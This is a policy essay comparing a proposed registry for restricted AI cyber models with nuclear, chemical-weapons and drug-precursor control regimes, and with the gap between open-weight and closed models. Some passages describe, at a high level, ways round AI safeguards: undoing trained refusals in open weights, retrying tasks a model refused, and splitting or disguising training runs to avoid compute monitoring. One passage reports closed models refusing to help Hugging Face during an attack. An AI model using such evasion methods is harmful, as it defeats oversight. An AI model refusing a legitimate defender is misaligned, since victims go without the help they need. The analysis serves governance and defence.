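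This is the best case for the comparison with nuclear material. At a big reprocessing plant, a bomb's worth of plutonium is smaller than the measurement error, while a large training run would clearly exceed an error of the same relative size. As the last row shows, the method can't replace a check on users, because an attack that needs only 40 chip-hours would be invisible in the accounts of any large data centre, even if its operator were honest.

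### Where the comparison fails

Nobody can yet make the measurement in that example if the operator is trying to cheat. Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least developed. Meters built into chips are one of them. H100s already count their own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware might be able to alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

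Measuring a data centre's electricity use is possible now, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that combines several signals has identified training jobs with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on jobs disguised as something else. A dishonest operator could also record a secret training run as ordinary customer use, and the total would still balance, much as it would at a nuclear plant that overstated its waste.

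A cheat could also make detection harder by splitting a training run across data centres. If ten data centres like the one above each did a tenth of a 10^25-operation run, each would hide about 700,000 chip-hours, a quarter of the smallest amount inspectors could reliably detect. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but methods for it are improving.

The more fundamental difficulty is that a chip-hour, unlike a kilogram of plutonium, becomes more useful every year as developers find better ways to train models. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Ansari lists both among the main threats to governing AI through computing power. The agency has kept its figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades. An equivalent figure for computing would need frequent cuts, and each cut would bring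 it closer to amounts too small for inspectors to detect.

Inspectors would also need to know how many chips existed when the agreement began. A government could hide a few thousand smuggled chips and declare the rest accurately, as Iraq did with its reactor fuel. Manufacturers' sales records would help expose this, because so few companies make the chips, but only if those companies and their governments agreed to share them.

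Nuclear accounting looks like a reasonable model for an agreement about very large training runs but a poor one for a registry of users. A registry could still use the IAEA's practice of matching shipments with receipts to check companies that resell access to a restricted model. The reseller would report how many requests each approved customer had made, and the provider would compare the total with the number it received. A reseller could defeat this by recording a stranger's requests under an approved customer's account, so customers should keep count as well. A hospital whose own software had sent 4,000 requests would then have reason to complain if the reseller reported 9,000.

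## Declaring and notifying: chemical weapons and drug precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention also depends on comparing one party's records with another's, but it covers an industry that mostly makes harmless products. A company that makes ballpoint pen ink may use thiodiglycol, which is one chemical step from mustard gas. The convention, in force since 1997, bans mustard gas but allows the company to keep using thiodiglycol, as long as its government reports how much the factory handles and lets inspectors visit.

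### Three schedules

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 is for toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as the nerve agent VX. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, have some legitimate uses, but industry doesn't make them in large amounts. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry does make in large amounts, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

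Governments must also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because such plants can often switch to other products (UK government guidance, 2016).

| Group | Example | Declare a site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | VX | Almost any amount (research and medical laboratories are exempt up to 100 g a year) | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
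| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

The 30-tonne limit for some unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine exists because nerve agents and mustard gas contain those elements. Schedule 2 has lower limits for its most dangerous chemicals. For BZ, a drug that incapacitates people, the limit is 1 kg for declaration and 10 kg for inspection. The UK government (2025) notes that the declaration limit for Schedule 2 sites is one-tenth of the inspection limit, so governments know about many sites that are too small for inspectors to visit.

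The schedules determine what companies report, but the ban is broader. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists once studied as a painkiller. It is more toxic than VX but appears on no schedule. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) confirmed that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon. This rule resembles a catch-all export control, but it mostly helps after an attack, since no laboratory had to declare its epibatidine beforehand.

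### Reports from national authorities

Companies report to an office of their own government, called the national authority. In Britain it is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes its work on declarations, inspections and licences. The authority sends the OPCW an account of the past year by 31 March. Before each year begins, it also reports what it expects plants to do with listed chemicals.

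Many governments submit their declarations late. Of the 102 states that submitted them in 2024, 76 met the deadline (OPCW, 2025). OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states that had reported relevant activities by the 2026 deadline and six that had reported having none.

The national authority doesn't pass on everything it collects. Under *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, an American company that only trades in listed chemicals reports its imports and exports to the US government. Officials add the figures to national totals, and the OPCW never receives the company's own report. An AI registry could divide the work the same way, with national offices keeping the details and sending a shared body only what it needs.

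### How OPCW chooses plants to inspect

At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,502 sites, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. The OPCW inspected 200 of them that year. The last column below shows how long the average site would wait between visits at that rate.

| Group | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
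| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

OPCW considers risk when choosing which Schedule 2 sites to inspect. It picks Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites at random, and a site already inspected under one category is less likely to be inspected under another. The convention also limits inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites to a combined 20 a year in any one country, however many plants the country has. Inspectors give the government five days' notice and normally stay for no more than a day. They check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant's activities are legal.

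In 2024 the inspectors took samples at only six of the 200 sites. They recorded no unresolved doubts about compliance, though 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 visits they asked for more information in the declaration, and three plants turned out not to qualify for inspection because of errors in their declarations. Routine inspection therefore mostly corrects paperwork. This is useful, because records that nobody checks tend to get worse, but it is unlikely to uncover a secret weapons programme, since a government would have good reason to keep one away from declared plants.

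The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and about 80 a year during it. It made 200 in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026. But by November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The United States, its largest contributor, had reportedly paid only 20 percent of its share as of October. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that the director-general had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. An international AI inspectorate that relied on yearly payments from one or two rich countries could stop just as suddenly.

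### Business secrets

A chemical company that makes no weapons may still worry that inspectors will learn how it makes its products. OPCW therefore has a confidentiality policy. Its deputy director-general described the policy as a balance between demonstrating compliance and protecting what states disclose (OPCW, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies which parts of a declaration other governments can see. According to the text posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), any member government can request the list of declared Schedule 2 sites. It learns each plant's owner, main activities and listed chemicals, but not its production capacity or the quantities it handles. A competitor would usually care more about those figures than about the chemicals' names.

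The OPCW can also keep a country's name secret. Eight states have declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and one asked not to be named, so OPCW reports call it only "a State Party". Arms-control experts generally believe it is South Korea, so this protection has worked less well than the rules for factories.

Secrecy rules don't stop hackers. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign that could have exposed confidential information. A central AI registry would be at least as attractive a target, since it would list the people who defend water and power systems and the tools they may use. This is another reason to leave most of the details with national offices.

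### The inspection that nobody has requested

If a government suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers or limiting chemical tests to detecting listed substances.

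As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. The main reason is probably political. The accuser has to make a formal charge against another government and perhaps reveal some of its own intelligence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can say that the OPCW has cleared it.

Governments also have milder options. Ukraine invited OPCW to send technical experts, who by March 2026 had made three visits and confirmed that battlefield samples contained a riot-control agent, which the convention bans in warfare. When accusations arose about chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, the governments involved exchanged letters and held talks. OPCW's director-general pointed out that the organisation had no authority to act there on its own initiative.

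Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, but OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. OPCW raised 26 questions about it and had resolved only seven by March 2026. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of undeclared weapons. Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection during the 11 years before his fall, but none did. OPCW already had special missions in Syria and the war made travel dangerous, which may partly explain why, but the missions depended heavily on a government that was trying to mislead them.

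An AI agreement could make enquiries less politically difficult by letting the inspectorate start them itself when certain evidence appeared, such as a large unexplained gap in a provider's logs, so that no government would have to make the accusation. Governments might resist giving an international body that power, as they have with the OPCW.

### Imports and exports that do not match

Each year, governments declare how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they sent to and received from other countries. For 2023, OPCW counted 1,613 transfers between members, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. In 567 of those 807, or 70 percent, the two governments' figures did not match. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives a similar rate for 2019, with 581 mismatches out of 817, or 71 percent.

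A mismatch means one government declared a transfer and the other didn't, or their figures differ by more than the threshold. Suppose a German company ships 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol to Brazil over a year, and the last 5 tonnes leave Hamburg in December and arrive in January. Germany declares 12 tonnes and Brazil declares 7. The difference is above the 1-tonne threshold, so the OPCW records a discrepancy although nobody has done anything wrong. The two declarations would be the same if thieves had taken the 5 tonnes on the way.

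Governments most often attributed mismatched records to differences in how they applied the agreed rules, according to a review by OPCW (2017). They had already tried to standardise the rules in 2008, when they agreed that an import or export meant a physical movement of the chemical between countries, according to a WTO publication. A sale on paper that left the goods in place would therefore not count. But a definition helps only if every customs office and company uses it, and 15 years later most of the larger transfers still did not match.

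Declarations of Schedule 1 chemicals match much more often. Governments declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sending and receiving governments had reported 28 of them. Officials presumably take more care over nerve agents than over ink ingredients, and there are far fewer shipments to track. Matching is also easier because both governments must notify the OPCW of each transfer beforehand, so they report on the same shipment rather than separately adding up annual totals.

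National AI registries that exchanged only totals would probably have the same trouble. An American office might count a Finnish water utility as one user while the Finnish office counted its six engineers. A shared number for each approval would prevent this, and a missing entry would then be a reason to investigate.

### Advance notice of drug ingredients

Controls on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, work one shipment at a time. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, has run a pre-export notification system called PEN Online since 2006. Only national authorities can use it.

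Suppose a medicine maker in Ghana orders 500 kg of pseudoephedrine from India. The chemical relieves a blocked nose, but criminals can turn it into methamphetamine. Before the shipment leaves, the Indian authority files a notice naming the exporter, the buyer, the quantity and the expected date. Ghana's authority can then check whether the buyer exists, has a permit and plausibly needs 500 kg. If it finds a problem, it objects, and India can stop the shipment. If Ghana doesn't answer in time, the shipment can go ahead.

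The system has registered users from 170 countries and territories, according to an INCB presentation. UN News (2026) puts participation higher, at more than 190, and reports that the system monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. Governments have sent about 500,000 notices since 2006, and the recipients have opened 85 percent of them, leaving about 75,000 unread. Since silence counts as consent, most of the shipments they covered probably left without any check by the importing country.

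A notice can be very useful if somebody reads it. In March 2025, authorities used the system to stop 3 tons of a fentanyl ingredient called 1-boc-4-piperidone, according to INCB and a press release from the United Nations in Ukraine. This seems to be the shipment that Global Issues' *UN drug alert stops shipment* (2026) describes in its full headline as enough for 1.6 billion lethal doses. But the system can only stop shipments that someone declares, not drums that a smuggler has labeled as cleaning fluid.

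The timing of that case was lucky, because the chemical had come under international control only in December 2024. A few months earlier, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to send a notice. Drug makers exploit delays in listing chemicals by switching to "designer precursors", close relatives of a listed chemical that are not yet listed themselves and are easy to convert into what the drug maker needs.

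Governments have responded by listing whole families of related chemicals at once. In 2024 they added two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs (INCB, 2025). The 16 were mostly slight variations on two chemicals, so a drug maker could no longer escape control by slightly changing the molecule. For chemicals that remain unlisted, exporters' governments can send voluntary notices through a second system, PEN Online Light. According to the French version of INCB's 2024 report, 66 importing governments regularly receive these notices.

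An AI control list would similarly need to cover related models. If it named only one version of a restricted model, a developer could retrain the model slightly and sell it under another name. Listing all models derived from the original would prevent that, though it wouldn't cover a rival's independently developed model with the same capabilities.

### Asking another country about one AI user

The most useful feature of PEN Online for an AI registry is that each query is limited to a single shipment. Ghana learns about one shipment to one Ghanaian buyer, and India doesn't have to disclose its exporters' other customers. The Finnish agency that vouches for a water utility could answer a similarly narrow query from an AI provider. It could confirm that a named engineer works at the utility without sharing the staff list, and the provider wouldn't have to reveal who else uses its model.

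The chemical schedules suggest when to send such a query. They classify chemicals by both danger and ordinary use, so phosgene plants face few requirements even though phosgene can kill. By the same logic, a query would be needed for writing working attack programs but not for looking for flaws in one's own code. The tonnage limits don't carry over, because an army needs a lot of mustard gas but an attacker may need only one program.

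Speed is a bigger difference. A drug shipment takes days or weeks to prepare, whereas an AI model answers in seconds. The requests a team of security engineers sends in a month could easily outnumber the notices PEN Online handles in a year. The provider would therefore have to ask about the engineer when she applied and when her approval came up for renewal, rather than for each request. A wait of several days would then be tolerable, except during an attack on her utility.

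The rule on silence would also need to change. It makes sense for medicines, because otherwise one slow office could leave a hospital without supplies. For a restricted AI model, leaving 15 percent of queries unread would be a serious gap. The provider could give the engineer a lower level of access until Finland answered, and withdraw that access if Finland objected.

It may be harder to find someone to ask, because most countries have an office that regulates medicines, but many have none that could judge whether a security consultant is genuine. It can also be unclear which country counts as the importer. A Kenyan company might employ an engineer in Portugal who runs an AI agent on a server in Singapore. Her employer's country is probably the best choice, since the main question is whether the company and her job are real.

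Even a competent authority may have bad motives. A government could object to an opposition newspaper's security staff getting a tool that would help them find the government's spyware, and it would learn from the query that they had applied. Applicants should therefore be able to choose another route, such as having an international press organisation vouch for them, and the provider should weigh their government's objection as evidence but not treat it as a veto.

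## States and suppliers outside the system

Asking another government about an applicant works only if that government takes part. Some states refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and later leave. Others remain in the treaty but obstruct it. Private dealers sell what their governments have promised not to sell, and buyers who can't get a licence sometimes build a substitute at home. Export officials have dealt with all four problems, with mixed results. AI companies already face a substitute in open-weight models, which anyone can run without applying for access.

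### Four states outside the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a weapon in 2006. A state that never signed does not violate the treaty by building a bomb, so other governments mostly responded by restricting what they sold to it.

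According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in direct response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, stopped its own nuclear exports to India a few years later, and urged other countries to do the same. Under the group's early guidelines, a supplier had to make sure that the IAEA could inspect whatever it sold, but the buyer could still run other reactors without inspection. In 1992 the group began requiring any state outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to open all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection before a member would sell it a reactor or fuel. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed this policy in 1995, according to *45 Nation Group OKs Landmark US-India Nuke Deal* (2008).

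The condition didn't persuade India, Pakistan or Israel to sign. Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty later in the 1990s, but they had already agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's plants, so the suppliers probably deserve only part of the credit. The suppliers were not fully united either. China joined the group in 2004 but kept building reactors in Pakistan, under an agreement that it said predated its membership.

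### The exception for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group dropped the condition for India, at the request of the Bush administration. India had offered to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones. It had also promised to sign an Additional Protocol for those plants, bring its export lists into line with the group's, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. The *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008) allows members to sell nuclear goods to India for use in inspected civilian plants, and requires them to tell each other about the most sensitive sales they approve.

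Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, welcomed the end of his country's isolation from the "nuclear mainstream" and called the decision a recognition of India's record of not spreading nuclear technology (Singh 2008, *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Supporters could add that 34 years of refusing to sell to India had not persuaded it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the exception would at least get inspectors into more Indian plants and commit a possible exporter to the group's rules.

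Critics replied that India was keeping its weapons while getting the trade that other countries had given up weapons to obtain. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom said the exception violated the treaty and condemned American pressure on six governments that had objected. Critics also commonly argued that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The exception set no automatic penalty for a new nuclear test. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out that the text does not directly mention future tests. Members agreed only to meet if one of them thought the circumstances required it.

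The old policy had stopped producing results with India, as supporters of the exception argued. But the exception named one country instead of setting conditions that any outsider could meet, so it gave Pakistan and Israel no reason to change anything. It also did little for American companies at first. By mid-2012 the French company Areva had supplied India with 300 tonnes of uranium, while US firms had not begun nuclear trade there. The Congressional Research Service explains that they were worried about an Indian law that could make a reactor's supplier liable for an accident.

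An AI registry would probably need to offer partial membership too. A government that would never let foreigners vet its armed forces might still accept checks on its banks and water utilities. The registry could admit those civilian users on published terms that are the same for every government in that position.

### Chemical trade with non-members

The Chemical Weapons Convention itself restricts members' trade with non-members. Since April 2000, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, with non-members. They may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, to them, but must first get a certificate from the buyer's government stating the quantity, the intended use, and the end users' names and addresses. The government must also certify that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or send them on to another country.

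Only four states are outside the convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. It's hard to say how many of the 193 members joined because of the trade limits, but the limits mattered to exporters. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American chemical companies lobbied in favor, partly because they would otherwise have lost sales to members.

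Countries with large chemical industries had much to lose by staying outside the system, but North Korea had very little to lose because it trades with few countries. Trade limits therefore work best on states that want to trade, which may not include the most dangerous outsiders.

AI companies could set a similar condition by offering restricted models only in countries where an agency answers queries about applicants. Most governments want their hospitals and power companies to have good defensive tools, so many would probably cooperate. But the condition would no longer give them a reason to do so once an equally good model is free to download.

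### Members and hosts that obstruct

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which changes its control list only by consensus. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have therefore been unable to add many of the items they wanted, and the list has fallen behind the technology it covers.

The Wassenaar list has no legal force until governments write it into their own laws, so members can also adopt controls that Wassenaar has not agreed on. Several did this in 2024, when they introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. The United States then let exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. In 2025 the EU expanded its own list to include items that Wassenaar had not agreed on. This approach is quicker, but exporters have to follow several national lists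 that may differ in detail, and a government can leave the arrangement at any time.

Consensus rules also let one member block a country from joining. India joined Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, but China has blocked its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If an AI registry needed unanimous agreement to add each new model or country, a single government could leave it out of date within months. It would be safer to let willing governments adopt an update and recognise each other's approvals.

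A government outside the system can still obstruct end-use checks, as China did when it refused American visits to exported supercomputers. For years this had few consequences for the Chinese buyers. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company due to be checked on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would start the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which has much stricter licence requirements.

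In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after Chinese officials allowed checks to go ahead. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed them. The threat of the Entity List apparently worked on China, which wanted the trade, but not on Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions. Even in China, visits still reach less than 1 percent of exported items.

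The policy can punish an honest company for its government's behaviour. This is deliberate, because a company about to lose its suppliers has a strong reason to complain to its own ministry. A milder version would be fairer for an AI registry. If a ministry kept blocking queries about its country's applicants, the provider could move those applicants to a lower level of access after a fixed period. A water engineer, for example, would lose the exploit-writing tools but could still use the model to review her own code.

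### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took designs for its centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, back to Pakistan and helped build the country's bomb. He later led a ring that sold the technology abroad, and in 2004 he confessed to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea. He said Pakistan's government and army had no part in it, but later contradicted himself.

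The ring spread its work across countries so that few people saw all of it. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya and shipped them through Dubai. Its owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found the parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. The following April, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls and to outlaw help for non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

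A treaty between governments could not have dealt with A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling ring by itself, because the ring relied on factories and shippers in countries with weak export laws. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 aimed to reduce the number of such countries. An AI registry would have similar weak points wherever nobody checks companies that resell accounts. An employee who stole a restricted model's weights would be harder to stop than Khan, because the thief would need only suitable chips, while Khan had to find firms to make thousands of precise parts.

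### India builds its own supercomputer

Cray built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the Bush administration spent two years arguing over how to keep the machine away from India's weapons designers. India gave up on the deal in December 1992. Nobody else wanted the machine, which used 11-year-old technology, so in 1993 it was still in a Cray factory in Wisconsin, where the company used its insides to test replacement parts.

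India had meanwhile spent $10 million on its own supercomputer, the Param, which its scientists built by linking as many as 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered, and that a Param cost $350,000. The 14 buyers included universities in Britain, Canada and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

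Supporters and opponents of export controls both cited India's Param supercomputer as evidence for their position. Lisa Kjaer of Cray said the US government had in effect created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group that opposed such sales, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

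Milhollin had a point about the newest Crays, which were still far more powerful than the Param, but his argument was weaker for the Cray that India had ordered. The controls may have delayed India by a few years, but they also left the United States with no say over how India used the replacement. India could run weapons calculations on a Param, or sell one to Iran, without US approval.

The United States gave up the kind of control over use that had come with an earlier sale. India's weather service had bought a Cray supercomputer to forecast monsoons, under conditions on its use. In 1992 the Times of India reported that engineers had asked to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused. The company cited this as evidence that the conditions worked. They stopped at least the people who asked openly, whereas the Param had no such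 conditions.

### Models that need no account

People can avoid an AI registry without building their own models by using ones that others have published. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a model's weights are public, its developer can never again monitor requests or ban users. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training.

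The refusals may be weak to begin with. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers retried the task a few times. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

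A registry of closed models is therefore worth most while those models can do things that downloadable ones can't. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

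How far open models lag depends on what researchers test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability, in a May 2026 estimate, and 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap on tests with private questions. Developers can't train on those questions, even by accident, so the results may better predict how models perform on new problems.

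| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

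All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public or selected testers could use. AI companies may have had stronger models in private, as Raschka notes, so open models are probably further behind the best model in existence.

In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Anthropic compared its ability to write complete exploits for flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser with that of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

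Anthropic has a commercial reason to make a free rival look dangerous, though it had less reason to show that the rival nearly equalled its own model. One benchmark also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at everything. Still, in June Anthropic had expected other developers to need 6 to 12 months to produce models of this class, and on this test one of them needed about two months.

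### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. A bank in the first Glasswing group had about four months with Mythos Preview before anyone could download GLM-5.3. An organisation that joined after the June expansion had about two months, and, going by the Chrome test, one that joined in September had no head start.

Even the longer estimates leave little time to spare. Suppose the Finnish water utility applies for a new restricted model on the day of its release, and the gap is 200 days. The provider takes 30 days to check the utility and its engineer. She spends 20 days finding a serious flaw in the pump controllers, and their manufacturer takes 60 days to fix it. The utility can install the fix only during a maintenance shutdown, which is another 90 days away:

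30 + 20 + 60 + 90 = 200 days

The utility finishes repairing the flaw on the day an attacker could find it with a downloaded model. Faster vetting would help, but repairs take up most of the 200 days. A registry should therefore admit the makers of widely used equipment first. If the pump manufacturer had found the flaw itself, every utility with those pumps could have started planning repairs sooner.

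Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A head start helps defenders only if it lasts until the fix is installed, so they may need to keep the details private until then. In biology a head start of a few months would be much less useful, because developing a vaccine usually takes far longer than patching a browser.

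Hardware requirements give defenders some extra time. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading open model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, described the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. The best open model that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below the top one on a general index.

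Most people who want to use Kimi K3 must therefore rent it from a company that runs it for them, and that company can check its customers and keep logs. A registry could include such companies even though it can't include the model. But an attacker can look for a host that doesn't check its customers, and may need that host only briefly. DeepSeek V4-Pro's attempts at AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $1.19 each. It didn't get as far as the best models, but an attacker can afford many attempts at that price.

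### Users who leave

Some critics think restriction is pointless or even harmful. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was already too late to keep strong hacking tools in safe hands. This was somewhat premature, because AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model then, was comparable to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. Mythos Preview had since made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The argument became much stronger in August, with GLM-5.3.

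A more serious objection is that restrictions drive honest users to models that nobody monitors. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argued in July 2026 that the US government's unpredictable decisions about access were encouraging people to adopt Chinese open-weight models. It cited figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between hundreds of models. In May, OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and Chinese companies about equally. In June, the month of the Fable 5 shutdown, their use of the American models rose by two-thirds and their use of the Chinese ones tripled.

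The shutdown was probably only one cause of the shift to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 came out the same month, Chinese models were much cheaper, and the shift was well under way before June. Chinese models' share of companies' usage on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in early July 2026, according to a Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence report cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Developers who shop around on a marketplace are more likely to switch than a hospital with a long contract.

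More direct evidence comes from Hacktron, a company that sells security testing, which measured how well open-weight models could replace closed ones in its product. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that the company did this because the government might put export controls on a closed model, or the model's maker might quietly make it worse at security tasks. They were more worried about hidden limits than open refusals, because a customer can't plan around a limit it doesn't know about.

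Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, asked closed frontier models for help while it was under attack, but they refused, @IT reports. The refusals did nothing to stop the attackers, and Hugging Face had to use a GLM model from Z.ai instead.

Critics of restriction can fairly cite this case, but it also supports registering defenders in advance. If Hugging Face had already been on a list that the providers trusted, their models could have helped it at once. The list would also need an emergency route for victims who had never applied, such as a few days' access while a national cybersecurity agency confirmed the attack.

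As with the Param, when users switch to a substitute, the supplier can no longer log what they do. If a security firm moves to a downloaded model, its former provider won't know if one of the firm's employees starts attacking customers. A registry can limit these losses by covering only the few capabilities that open models lack, and by approving honest applicants before they give up waiting. It can't do much about determined attackers, who would have avoided it anyway.

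### China's draft controls

Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government has more influence over this gap than any registry would. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

According to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, China's draft controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents designed for uses such as national defence. Exporting other powerful models would require a licence. The controls would cover model weights and things that developers rarely publish, such as training methods and source code.

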